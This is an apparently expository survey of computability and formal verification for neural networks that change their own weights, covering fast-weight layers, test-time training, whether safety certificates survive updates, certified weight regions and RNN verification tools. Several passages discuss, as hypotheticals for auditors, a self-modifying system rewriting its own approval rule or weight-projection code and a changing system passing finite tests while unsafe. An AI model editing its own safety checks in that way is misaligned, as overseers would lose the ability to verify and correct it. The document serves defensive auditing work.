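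If a program generates the weight changes, or a computable learning rule produces them from computable inputs, an ordinary computer can simulate the network and its updates together. The network then can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. But the halting problem and the other undecidable questions remain, because they already arise for Siegelmann and Sontag's network, whose weights are fixed.

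The two researchers suggest that nature might produce uncomputable patterns, for example through randomness. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable, but it doesn't help a network find correct answers that a computer couldn't. A computer can go through the possible tosses and calculate how likely the network is to accept or reject. If the network answers correctly with probability at least 2/3, the computer can find the correct answer without tossing any coins.

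Data from the outside world may not come from any known program, but an auditor with a log of the data and the random numbers used can replay any past run. For future runs, the auditor can treat the data as a free input and analyse what the network could do under every permitted sequence.

Cabessa and Siegelmann also argue that small random noise limits these networks to recognising regular languages. They treat the weights as part of the state and apply Maass and Orponen's theorem. But that theorem requires the current state and input to determine the distribution of the next state, which isn't generally true when the weights change on an arbitrary timetable. For example, a bias could hold the answer for a string of n 1s at step n, and the network could read it correctly despite small noise in its units.

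### Gradient descent as a computer

Gradient descent is a computable rule, so it can't exceed a Turing machine in this way. But it can carry out complicated computations if someone designs the network for that purpose. In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) asks whether one can always redesign a network so that gradient descent finds good weights.

Suppose a Turing machine that halts on every input computes good weights for a network from its training data. Welper adds layers to the network so that gradient descent arrives at the same weights, in k + 1 steps if the machine takes k.

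In the simplest version, each possible configuration of the machine, including what is on its tapes, corresponds to one corner of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions. The current point on the simplex is one of the network's trainable weight vectors. If the machine goes from configuration A to B and then to C, the loss function is shaped so that it falls most steeply towards B at corner A, and towards C at corner B. A variant of gradient descent called the Frank–Wolfe method picks the corner in the steepest direction and, with the step size used here, moves all the way there, so each training step reproduces one step of the machine.

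The machine also needs the training labels, which affect gradient descent only through the loss. The first training step copies them into some of the network's weights and switches the output to the part of the network that simulates the machine. When the machine halts, the last step switches the output back to the original network, which now uses the weights the machine computed.

This version needs an enormous number of units. For a machine with |Q| internal states and d tapes of length τ, the bound on the width of the extra layers is |Q| × 2^(dτ) × τ^d, plus a term for the labels. With 10 internal states and two tapes of 100 cells, that is about 10^65. Welper calls the result questionable because a network that large could simply store the right output for every possible input.

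A second version stores the tapes and the head positions in separate weights. Its width bound is 2^d × |Q| + 2dτ plus a term for the labels, so the same machine needs only 440 units plus that term. With this version, however, the loss may rise as well as fall during training.

The width of the second version grows only in proportion to the tape length, so predicting where training will end can be as hard as predicting the result of any halting computation that fits on a tape of that length. The design relies on special components, including operations that block gradients along chosen paths, and does not show that ordinary training runs are this hard to predict. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every computable class of functions, whether the class can be learned from examples, but this concerns classes of functions, not the behaviour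 of a particular network.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

Developers often freeze a model's weights after training, but some architectures include a learning rule in their normal operation. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe a family of them called fast-weight programmers, which go back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s. A "slow" network, whose weights stay fixed after training, turns each input into three vectors: a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t. The "fast" weights W_t then change, and the layer uses them to produce its output y_t:

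W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = W_t q_t

The update stores a value under a key, and a query equal to that key retrieves the value. A transformer layer without the softmax in its attention computes exactly the same outputs as a network that stores and retrieves values this way.

Storing the same pair twice causes a problem. If the key is (0, 1, 0), the first update writes v into the second column of W. The second update adds v again, so the query now returns 2v. The delta rule avoids this by first checking what W already returns for the key, and then adding only a correction:

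W_t = W_{t-1} + β_t (v_t − W_{t-1} k_t) k_tᵀ

If W already returns v_t for k_t, the update leaves W unchanged. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between W k_t and v_t, with learning rate β_t. With a single weight, it is the example from earlier in this section.

Several recent models differ mainly in what they do to the old weights before adding something new:

| Model | What multiplies the old weights |
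|---|---|
| Original fast-weight programmer | 1 |
| RetNet | A constant between 0 and 1 |
| Mamba2 | A number that depends on the input |
| Gated linear attention | A separate number for each row, depending on the input |
| DeltaNet (uses the delta rule) | The matrix I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ, which depends on the input |

In every row, once the layer's input is fixed, the new weights are a linear function of the old ones plus a term that doesn't depend on them. These layers are therefore state-space layers whose state is a matrix. Activation functions between stacked layers still make the whole network nonlinear.

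Alsmann and Lange's undecidability proof also applies to some of these networks. If the key is always the number 1, the original model's update becomes h_t = h_{t-1} + v_t and RetNet's becomes h_t = λh_{t-1} + v_t. The proof needs only these two updates, with λ = 1/4 in the second, and ReLU layers between them. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for networks that can combine both updates, if they use exact arithmetic and no normalisation.

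### A matrix that rewrites itself

In a fast-weight programmer, fixed slow weights control the updates to the fast weights. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) uses a single matrix for both roles. The matrix W_{t-1} multiplies the input to produce the output, a key, a query and a learning rate. The same matrix then computes the value from the query, and the delta rule updates the whole matrix. Training sets only the initial matrix W_0.

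The old matrix still carries over linearly, but the correction multiplies several quantities that all depend on that matrix. Even if the model didn't apply softmax and sigmoid to some of these quantities, the correction would contain fourth powers of the weights. Results about state-space layers therefore don't apply directly to this model.

A smaller change is to feed the layer's previous output back into the slow network. The keys, values and learning rate then depend on the earlier fast weights through a tanh, so this update isn't linear in the state either.

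### What the different updates can compute

The parity problem, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is a useful test of these rules. DeltaNet can solve it with one fast weight if β_t can be as large as 2. When the key is 1 and the value is 0, setting β_t = 2 gives the update w ← −w, and setting β_t = 0 leaves w unchanged. If a start marker first sets w to 1, and the network then uses β_t = 2 for each 1 it reads and β_t = 0 for each 0, the sign of w gives the answer. According to Irie and Gershman, the other models in the table fail at parity. Their factors are never negative, so they can't flip the sign.

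Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, tested trained models on this problem. Their DeltaNet kept β_t below 1, so it couldn't flip the sign either. A sequence counted as correct only if the model got every position right:

| Model | Correct at lengths seen in training | Correct at longer lengths |
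|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | 47.1% | 0.1% |
| Original fast-weight programmer | 77.9% | 0.2% |
| DeltaNet | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| DeltaNet with output fed back | 100% | 100% |
| Self-referential matrix | 100% | 100% |

DeltaNet's score at familiar lengths gave little warning that it would fail on longer strings. The perfect test scores also don't prove that those models are right at every length.

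Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber leave open how much computational power self-reference adds. They suggest comparing self-referential matrices with self-modifying automata, which can change their own transition tables as they run. The least restricted of these automata are Turing complete, but nobody has shown that self-referential matrices have the same power.

A model's number format can also change what it can compute. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that diagonal state-space models with non-negative factors can't count modulo an even number, such as 2 for parity, in floating-point arithmetic, but can with unsigned integers. An auditor therefore needs to know the number format as well as the update rule.

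### Test-time training

Test-time training layers extend the delta rule to more complicated learners. The state of such a layer is the weights of a small inner network f_W, and each token triggers a gradient step that brings f_W(k_t) closer to v_t. This step is the delta rule if f_W only multiplies its input by a matrix, but the gradient is a nonlinear function of W if f_W has a hidden layer with an activation function.

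Updating after every token is slow, because each gradient has to wait for the previous update. Some recent designs therefore divide the text into chunks of, say, 512 tokens and compute all the gradients in a chunk from the weights at its start. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) combines this with a separate learning rate, momentum factor and decay factor for each token:

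M_t = β_t M_{t-1} + η_t G_t

W_t = γ_t W_{t-1} + M_t

Here M_t is the momentum and G_t is the negative gradient. The factors β_t, η_t and γ_t depend on the input but not on W or M. The paper proves that a single formula gives the exact result at the end of a chunk. For a chunk of two tokens with β = 0.5 and η = γ = 1, it is

W_2 = W_0 + 0.75M_0 + 1.5G_1 + G_2

The terms with W_0 and M_0 are linear in the state at the start of the chunk, but the gradients are generally nonlinear in that state because they depend on W_0 through the inner network.

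Chunking can change the behaviour of even a simple learner. In the one-weight example, 44 separate updates reduce the influence of the starting weight to less than 1%. If the model computes all 44 gradients from the starting weight and then adds them up, the result is

w_44 = −3.4w_0 + 0.1(y_1 + ... + y_44)

The starting weight now has 3.4 times its original influence, with the opposite sign. Further chunks would make the weight grow without limit unless the data compensated. A smaller learning rate would prevent this, but a stability proof for one update schedule doesn't automatically apply to another.

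Evidence about what test-time training layers can do comes largely from experiments. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* reports models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that found a passkey hidden in a long text more than 90% of the time, even in texts eight times as long as those used in training. The test measures how well trained models retrieve information, not which computations the update rule allows. The models also include an attention mechanism for nearby tokens, because a token can't influence later tokens in the same chunk through the fast weights.

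Another recent method, In-Place TTT by Feng and colleagues, updates existing matrices in a language model's feed-forward layers. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes the update as adding outer products of vectors, such as v_t k_tᵀ. The old matrix enters the update linearly, but the added terms depend on activations that the model may have computed with weights it had already changed in lower layers.

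When a network changes its own weights as it runs, some of the matrices in the file that an auditor inspects are only starting values. If the system restores these values before every prompt, the maximum length of a prompt and its answer limits the number of updates, so the auditor's question covers a bounded number of steps. If the changes persist from one prompt to the next, the number of updates has no such limit.

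## Whether a verified property survives the next update

A proof that a network is safe with its present weights may not apply once the network changes them. If the changes persist from one prompt to the next, an auditor faces a long series of different networks. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can keep a certificate of safety. His theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it.

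### Self-modification as an operation on programs

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as any computable function Φ that turns every program into another program. Starting from a program x_0, Φ produces the sequence x_1 = Φ(x_0), x_2 = Φ(x_1) and so on. A safety property is extensional, meaning that whether a program is safe depends only on the function it computes.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

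- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and Φ turns it into another unsafe program.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- If two programs compute the same function, the programs that Φ makes from them also compute the same function.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its status (safe or unsafe) unchanged.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ leaves this program's status unchanged". This property is extensional by the third assumption. It is also non-trivial, because the program that never answers has it and the safe program that becomes unsafe does not. The property is therefore undecidable.

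### Programs that are already known to be safe

The theorem covers all programs, including unsafe ones, but an auditor usually starts with a system that has passed a check. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless deduces that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next step.

His own example shows that this doesn't follow. A program counts as safe if it halts on every input, and Φ keeps a program's answer to input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm given a program known to be safe can always correctly answer that it won't stay safe. The theorem still holds for this Φ, but only because every unsafe program stays unsafe, which makes deciding whether a program's status will change the same as deciding whether it is safe now.

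The claim can still be proved with a different example. Let a program be safe if it halts on every input and never outputs 1, and let Φ add 1 to every output. For any Turing machine M, the earlier program can be adapted so that, on input n, it runs M for n steps, then outputs 0 if M has halted and 2 if it hasn't. All of these programs are safe, but after the update they output 1 if M has halted and 3 if it hasn't, so they stay safe exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can therefore always predict whether safety will last, even for programs known to be safe and a single simple update rule.

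Under the same rule, a system can keep its certificate even as it changes. A program that outputs 2 on every input outputs 3 after one update, then 4, then 5. Each update changes the function it computes, but its output is always at least 2, so its certificate stays valid forever.

Gradient descent also violates the theorem's third assumption. A model that predicts y as abx, with trainable weights a and b, gives the same predictions with weights (1, 1) as with (2, 0.5). With x = 1, a target of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes these weights to (0.9, 0.9) and (1.95, 0.3). The products are now 0.81 and 0.585, so the two models no longer give the same predictions. Whether a trained network stays safe can therefore depend on its weights as well as on the function it computes, so the proof from Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply. A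 reduction that simulates a machine in the network could still prove undecidability.

### Checking the next version before using it

An auditor who knows Φ can compute the next version of a program without running it. If the updated systems belong to a class where the property is decidable, such as ReLU networks that run for a fixed number of steps, the auditor can decide whether the property survives any fixed number of updates. When the update depends on new data, the auditor can wait for the data or check every update the permitted data could cause.

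Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking takes time and that the new version may act before the check is finished. This is true if the system switches immediately, but a developer can keep the old version in service until the new one passes. He discusses a similar arrangement in which the system stops after each change to be checked again, and notes that this makes the system slower and less available. Waiting is practical for a model updated once a month, but much less so for a layer that changes its weights after every 512 tokens.

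Rechecking also gives no guarantee about future versions. Whether any of them will be unsafe is a reachability question about the enlarged state, with no limit on the number of steps. This question is undecidable for the broad classes of networks in earlier sections if they use exact arithmetic.

For finite machines, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem. He accepts that exhaustive search can check one finite system, but argues that self-modification could produce a different one, so a guarantee would have to cover them all. However, if the updates stay within a device's fixed memory, every later version is a state of the same device, so the same search covers it. The theorem becomes relevant if the system can keep adding memory, or if one guarantee has to hold for hardware of every size.

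Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. In his view, a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and self-modifying, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a program that checks a written proof line by line can be short and never change, even if the proof concerns a very complicated system. Finding the proof is harder, but the supervised system can be required to do it. Gumbau Mezquita describes this option himself and notes that it prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

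His warning about testing is more convincing. Suppose that version t of a system behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on all larger inputs. If the auditor tests each version t only on inputs 0 to t, every version passes but is unsafe. He proves that a series like this exists for any checker that tests only finitely many inputs at each stage and approves whenever the system behaves correctly on them. The proof doesn't cover static analysis, because a single inequality about the weights can establish how the network behaves on infinitely many inputs.

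### A safety margin that covers 15 updates

Consider a model that computes the score

s = w1 x1 + w2 x2

where x1 and x2 can be any numbers between 0 and 1. The score must never exceed 1. An input can set x to 1 wherever the weight is positive and to 0 elsewhere, so the largest possible score is the sum of the positive weights. With w = (0.3, 0.4) it is 0.7, which leaves a margin of 0.3.

If each update moves each weight by at most 0.01, it can raise the largest score by at most 0.02. The model is therefore safe for 15 updates without another check, whatever data it learns from. A 16th update could bring the largest score to 1.02.

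The weights will usually have moved less than this worst case. If they are (0.32, 0.41) after 15 updates, the largest score is 0.73, and the remaining margin of 0.27 covers another 13 updates. Rechecking this model takes one addition, but rechecking a large network might take hours, and the margin determines how often the auditor has to do it. The auditor also needs a bound on how much a small change in the weights can change the output, which is harder to find for a deep network because later layers can magnify the change.

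Smaller and smaller updates can make a finite margin last forever. If the limit on each weight's movement starts at 0.01 and falls by 10% after every update, the total movement is at most

0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 0.1

The largest score then never exceeds 0.9. This works only if the learning rule slows down, which may not be possible in a system that has to keep adapting.

Limiting how much the training data may change also bounds the weights. The one-weight learner from the previous section follows w ← 0.9w + 0.1y when x = 1. Suppose someone may alter each target y by up to 0.2. Each alteration moves the weight by at most 0.02, and its effect then shrinks by a tenth at every step. Altered and unaltered training therefore give weights at most 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 apart, however long training continues. An auditor can train once on the recorded data and then verify the property for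 every weight within 0.2 of the result. With x = 5, the gap between the two weights grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, so no permanent bound exists.

### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

A developer can limit the weights to a safe range instead of predicting where learning will take them. In the two-weight example, every pair of weights between 0 and 0.5 is safe because the score can't exceed 1. After each update, the system can move any weight outside this range to the nearest end of it, an operation called projection. If an update produces (0.56, 0.42), the system uses (0.5, 0.42). The guarantee then holds after any number of updates, regardless of the data, learning rule or step size.

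Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They want an update method that keeps a model's expected error on an earlier task below a chosen limit, whatever the new dataset. A method that never changes the model would meet this requirement, so they look for a large region around the current weights in which every choice of weights keeps the error below the limit. For several earlier tasks, they keep the weights inside the intersection of the tasks' regions.

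Finding the largest region of weights for which the property holds is intractable if the region can have any shape. The regions used are therefore mainly boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Interval arithmetic then gives bounds on the output for all the weights in a box. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(wx) with x = 2 and w between 0.2 and 0.4. Its value lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If the weight from that unit to the output lies between 1 and 1.5, the output lies between 0.4 and 1.2. Calculating such bounds for a whole network takes at most four times as long as running it once.

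The method searches for a good box using gradient steps that enlarge it while penalising any violation of the error limit. It then calculates a separate certificate for that box, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the search worked.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-weight example, the box with both upper limits at 0.5 has an area of 0.25. Upper limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are just as safe but give an area of only 0.21. If a new task needs the second weight to be 0.65, only the smaller box allows it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw a similar effect in a search of 1,000 iterations. The box was still growing at the end, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task had appeared early. The search seemed to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while almost freezing the important ones. The researchers therefore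 save several boxes during the search. When the model learns something new, they can use whichever box is closest to the proposed weights or works best on the current data.

Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate the range of a network's outputs. Suppose a hidden unit's value h lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes a = h and b = h and outputs a − b. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate in wide and deep networks. Because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, the certified limits on changes to early layers can become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen.

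Recurrent networks pose an additional problem for interval arithmetic. They use the same weight at every step, but interval arithmetic lets it take a different value each time, so the computed range can be too wide. If a weight w lies between −1 and 1, two linear steps multiply the state by w², which lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

### What the certificate covers

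The guarantee in *Provably Safe Model Updates* concerns average accuracy on data like that of the earlier task. It therefore differs from the guarantee in the two-weight example, which covers every input. The examples used to measure accuracy are only a sample, so the certificate needs a correction. For errors between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a permitted failure probability β, one must subtract

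√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

from the measured accuracy. Suppose a network gets at least 95% of 10,000 examples right everywhere in the box. With β = 0.01, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is at least 93.5% with 99% confidence. With a single example, the correction is larger than 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing. The formula also assumes that the sample didn't influence the choice of box, so an auditor should calculate the final certificate on fresh examples.

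In one experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided the MNIST images of handwritten digits into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer on the tasks in turn, and repeated this 100 times with different divisions. They compared their method with ordinary training, two standard methods for reducing forgetting, and InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with a large box of weights and shrinks it until the accuracy is high enough.

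When the model knew which task each image came from, all the methods designed to reduce forgetting worked well. When it didn't, average accuracy fell as the number of tasks rose. The new method remained competitive with the others and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy, while InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse. Storing old examples helped. In the hardest setting, where the model had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far, the new method with 15,000 stored examples outperformed A-GEM, which also reuses old examples.

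The researchers also tested larger image classifiers and text classifiers built on language-model embeddings. They say the method can in principle be used with models of any size, but acknowledge that useful guarantees for large models require careful design. None of these experiments involves a recurrent network that changes its weights while it runs.

For such a network, projection can preserve the earlier bound on the state of a contraction. Suppose projection keeps the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix W_t at or below 0.9, and the length of the input term U_t x_t + b_t never exceeds 1. Then a ReLU or tanh network that starts at zero stays within 10 of zero, even if the weights change at every step and depend on the state. One short proof therefore covers any number of time steps and updates.

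Restricting updates to a fixed region rules out some safe ones. An alternative is to require a proof with each update. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a "verification-preserving model update" as a procedure that takes a formal model and its safety proof and produces a new model and a new proof. Its models describe systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, rather than neural networks. Doing the same for a network would require a procedure that repairs the proof each time the weights change.

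### Systems that change how they learn

A certified region of weight space is defined for one architecture. If a system adds units or replaces its learning algorithm, the new version may no longer correspond to any point in that region. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can change their architecture, learning algorithm, hardware and even the rule for approving changes. Such an agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility, a numerical measure of how well it is doing. The paper examines whether the agent will still be able to learn reliably from data.

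Whether a verified property survives the next update depends on how flexible the network's possible predictors are. The usual measure for yes-or-no predictors is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. Predictors of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single point either way but can't label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no". A class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that enough examples will lead to a nearly optimal predictor from the class with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data.

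In the revised version of their paper, Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee exactly when the union of all the predictor classes it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. The first version instead put a limit on each class separately, which isn't enough by itself. A class with only one predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can choose among infinitely many such classes after seeing the data may be able to fit anything.

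A proposed "two-gate" rule allows a change only if the new predictors belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is below a limit, and the error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any predictor in that family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting.

Suppose ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, so the measured error has to fall by 0.05. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the old true error was at least 0.28 and the new one is at most 0.27. With high probability, every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least 0.01, and an agent that starts with a true error of 0.30 can make at most 30 changes. It can use the same validation set each time, because ε already bounds the gap between measured and true error for every predictor in the family.

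In one experiment in the first version, an agent that kept increasing its capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with a capacity limit. In another, an agent that stopped after a fixed total of learning-rate steps had a smaller gap between training and test loss than one that continued. The revised version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, no longer reports experiments. The proof that agents will destroy their own ability to learn assumes that their utility directly rewards extra capacity. Large networks often generalise well despite their high capacity, so losing a guarantee that covers every possible distribution doesn't mean that learning will fail on the data an agent actually meets.

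A device with fixed memory always satisfies the criterion, but this may be of little use. A system with B bits of memory can represent at most 2^B predictors, and a class of that size has a VC dimension of at most B. For the language model with 112 billion bits of changing weights, this general bound would be informative only with well over 112 billion examples, so a useful limit on capacity has to be much lower than the one memory imposes.

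The two-gate rule also protects only average performance on data like the validation set. A change could pass both gates and still introduce a forbidden output on a rare input, so an auditor would have to add a separate safety check. If the agent can edit the rule itself, the guarantee holds only if every edit keeps the capacity limit. Likewise, if a system can rewrite the projection code that returns its weights to the certified region, the auditor has to verify changes to that code.

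## Proving properties of trained recurrent networks

An auditor who wants to certify a set of weights, or a whole region of them, needs a tool that can prove properties of a recurrent network. Existing tools work only on small networks and usually for a limited number of steps. Most check robustness, partly because it is easy to define. Bollig points out that it is very hard to specify exactly which pictures show a dog, but one can say precisely what it means for small changes not to affect a picture's label.

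### How bounds widen

Take again the one-unit network h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), starting at zero. Suppose the recorded inputs are 1, 2, −2, 1, −1 and 2, and an attacker may change each of them by up to 1. The first input then lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic adds the lower ends, adds the upper ends, and applies ReLU to both results:

| Step | Permitted input | State without changes | Bounds on the state |
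|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | −3 to −1 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | −2 to 0 | 1 | 0 to 6 |
| 6 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 1 to 9 |

After six steps the interval is four times as wide as after one. The network adds up its inputs, so the attacker's changes accumulate. No better tool could narrow the interval, because the attacker can reach 9 by always choosing the largest permitted input.

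With two or more units, the bounds can widen even when the states don't. Consider this network, which has no inputs:

a ← ReLU(0.6a − 0.6b + 10)

b ← ReLU(0.6a + 0.6b − 2)

The network has a rest state at a = b = 10. Suppose both units start somewhere between 9 and 11. The distance from the rest state shrinks by 28% every two steps, so after ten steps both units are between 9.8 and 10.2. Interval arithmetic widens the range by a factor of 1.2 at every step, so after ten steps it puts both units between 3.8 and 16.2. As in the previous section, the error arises because interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent.

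An auditor can avoid this error by unrolling the network and giving the result to a complete verifier, which keeps track of how the units are related. But the unrolled network grows with every step, and some applications need hundreds of steps.

### Guessing an invariant

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) replaces the loop with questions about a single step. Its running example is the same one-unit network, now with inputs between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the state can reach 16 within five steps. It can't, because each step adds at most 3.

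To prove this without unrolling, they treat the old state m as an ordinary input and add one more input, t, for the step number. A verifier could now choose an impossible value for m, so they limit it with a guessed invariant:

m ≤ 3(t − 1)

This holds at the first step, where m = 0. A feed-forward verifier, in their case Marabou, then answers two questions:

- If m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3, can the new state exceed 3t? If not, the guess holds at every step.
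- If t is also at most 5, can the new state reach 16? If not, the claim is true.

The answer to both is no. The network has gained one input, whereas unrolling would have made it five times as large.

The tool finds α = 3 by binary search over invariants of the form m ≤ α(t − 1). Suppose the search starts with α between −8 and 8. It first tries 0, which fails the first question because a single input of 3 breaks the limit. It then tries 4, which passes the first question but is too weak to prove the claim because it allows a state of 4 × 4 + 3 = 19. Next it tries 2, which fails the first question, and then 3, which passes both.

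With several memory units in a layer, the limits depend on one another. One of their examples has the form

a ← ReLU(a + b − x)

b ← ReLU(b − a + x)

with x between −3 and 3. Unit b can grow by 3 at every step, so its limit must allow at least that. Because b feeds into a, the limit for a must then allow 9 per step for a run of three steps, and 60 per step for a run of 20. The tool uses an integer programming solver to choose all the limits in a layer together.

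Jacoby and colleagues tested this on six networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. Each had about 220 units, but only two, four or eight memory units in each recurrent layer. They took 25 sample inputs, held each constant over time, and asked whether changes of up to 0.01 in each coordinate could lift the second most likely speaker above the first. They repeated this for every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 questions. The tool proved robustness in 1,919 cases, or 67%, and was inconclusive in the rest. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes.

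For a run of 180 steps on a smaller network, the tool needed 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, hadn't finished after 24 hours.

The 67% result is slightly weaker than it seems, because each question covers only the runner-up, and a change might still lift the third most likely speaker to the top. The tool also proved fewer claims at longer lengths. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the form of the invariant, whose limits keep rising with t while the real states usually don't. In the first section's network h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t), for example, the state never exceeds 2, but the best limit of the form α(t − 1) on the previous state has α = 1, which allows a state of 10.5 at step 20. The constant limit h ≤ 2 is much tighter and holds at every step, but it doesn't have the required form.

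No algorithm finds a suitable invariant whenever one exists, so every tool of this kind has to restrict its search. The restriction doesn't affect soundness, since the verifier checks each candidate invariant before using it.

### Bounds made of straight lines

Another family of methods keeps the unrolled network but replaces exact search with bounds that are quick to compute. Instead of two numbers for each unit, these methods store two linear formulas, one that is never above the unit's value and one that is never below it. For the two-unit network that rests at 10, substituting one step into the next gives, after two steps,

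a = 10 − 0.72(b_0 − 10)

b = 10 + 0.72(a_0 − 10)

where a_0 and b_0 are the starting values. The formulas show that both units stay within 0.72 of 10, which is exactly right.

Tools that use linear bounds lose precision when a unit's input can be either positive or negative. If v lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(v) bends at zero, and the usual linear bounds are 0.5v from below and 0.5v + 0.5 from above. For a network that computes ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), which always equals v, these bounds give an upper limit of v + 0.5. The calculated maximum is therefore 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. In a recurrent network, this error carries into the next step and may grow.

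Considering v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 separately removes the error, because ReLU is a straight line in each case, but each split doubles the number of cases. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore split only the units that seem to matter most. They estimate each unit's contribution to the output with SHAP, a standard attribution method, and split units from earlier steps first, since an early error passes through all the later steps. The tool returns "unknown" when it reaches its split limit.

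The tests used simple ReLU and tanh networks on images and pen strokes presented as sequences. Splitting certified more inputs and gave tighter margins than linear bounds alone, but the running time rose with sequence length and the number of splits. For tanh, a split tightens the bounds but does not make them exact, because the curve is not straight on either side of zero.

Attribution scores are often unreliable as explanations, but here they are used only to choose which units to split first. A poor choice can slow the verification but can't produce a false certificate.

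### LSTMs and speech

LSTMs are harder because their gates multiply signals. One such product is sigmoid(x) × tanh(y), a curved surface over the two inputs, so a linear bound is a plane above or below the surface. No simple formula gives the best plane. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) find a good one by sampling points on the surface and using linear programming to fit the closest plane that lies below all of them. The surface may still dip below the plane between the samples, so they calculate the largest such dip and lower the plane by that amount, which makes the bound sound.

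The closest plane isn't always the most useful for proving a particular claim. In one example, a single LSTM cell chooses between two classes for an input between −1.2 and 1.2. The correct class always leads by at least about 0.1, but with the first set of planes, the tool Prover can prove only that it is no more than 0.11 behind. Prover therefore computes several valid planes for each product and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that gives the best final bound. Any weighted average of valid planes is also valid, so the search can't make the result unsound. With the mixed planes, Prover certifies the example.

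Ryou and colleagues describe Prover as the first tool to certify realistic speech classifiers. Given a recording of "stop", for example, it tries to prove that no sufficiently quiet noise would make the network classify the recording as "go". It also has to bound the output of the preprocessing, which squares the signal's frequency components and takes logarithms. Each certificate covers only one recording with quiet noise added, so it doesn't establish that the network recognises "stop" in every voice.

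### Exact sets of reachable states

Zhang and Xu compute the exact set of reachable states for ReLU networks that run in a loop without outside inputs. They describe the set with a hybrid zonotope, which combines continuous variables with variables that can only be −1 or 1. Each two-valued variable indicates whether one unit is active. Only unstable units, which can be active or inactive, need such a variable, so the number of unstable units determines the size of the description.

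The example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units imitates the carts, and another with eight imitates a controller. The analysis follows the system from a small box of starting positions and speeds to the fifth time step. Over those steps, the cumulative number of unstable units rises from three to nine. With one two-valued variable for each unstable unit, there are at most 512 combinations, which is few enough for an exact answer.

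For larger problems, an auditor can limit the number of two-valued variables. The method then approximates the remaining unstable units by replacing the bend in ReLU with a triangle that contains it. The triangle has an area of 1.5 for a unit whose input lies between −1 and 3, and 0.15 for one whose input lies between −0.1 and 3. The method keeps the units with the largest triangles exact. With a limit of two variables, the carts' computed reachable sets are larger than the exact ones but still contain them, so a safety proof remains valid.

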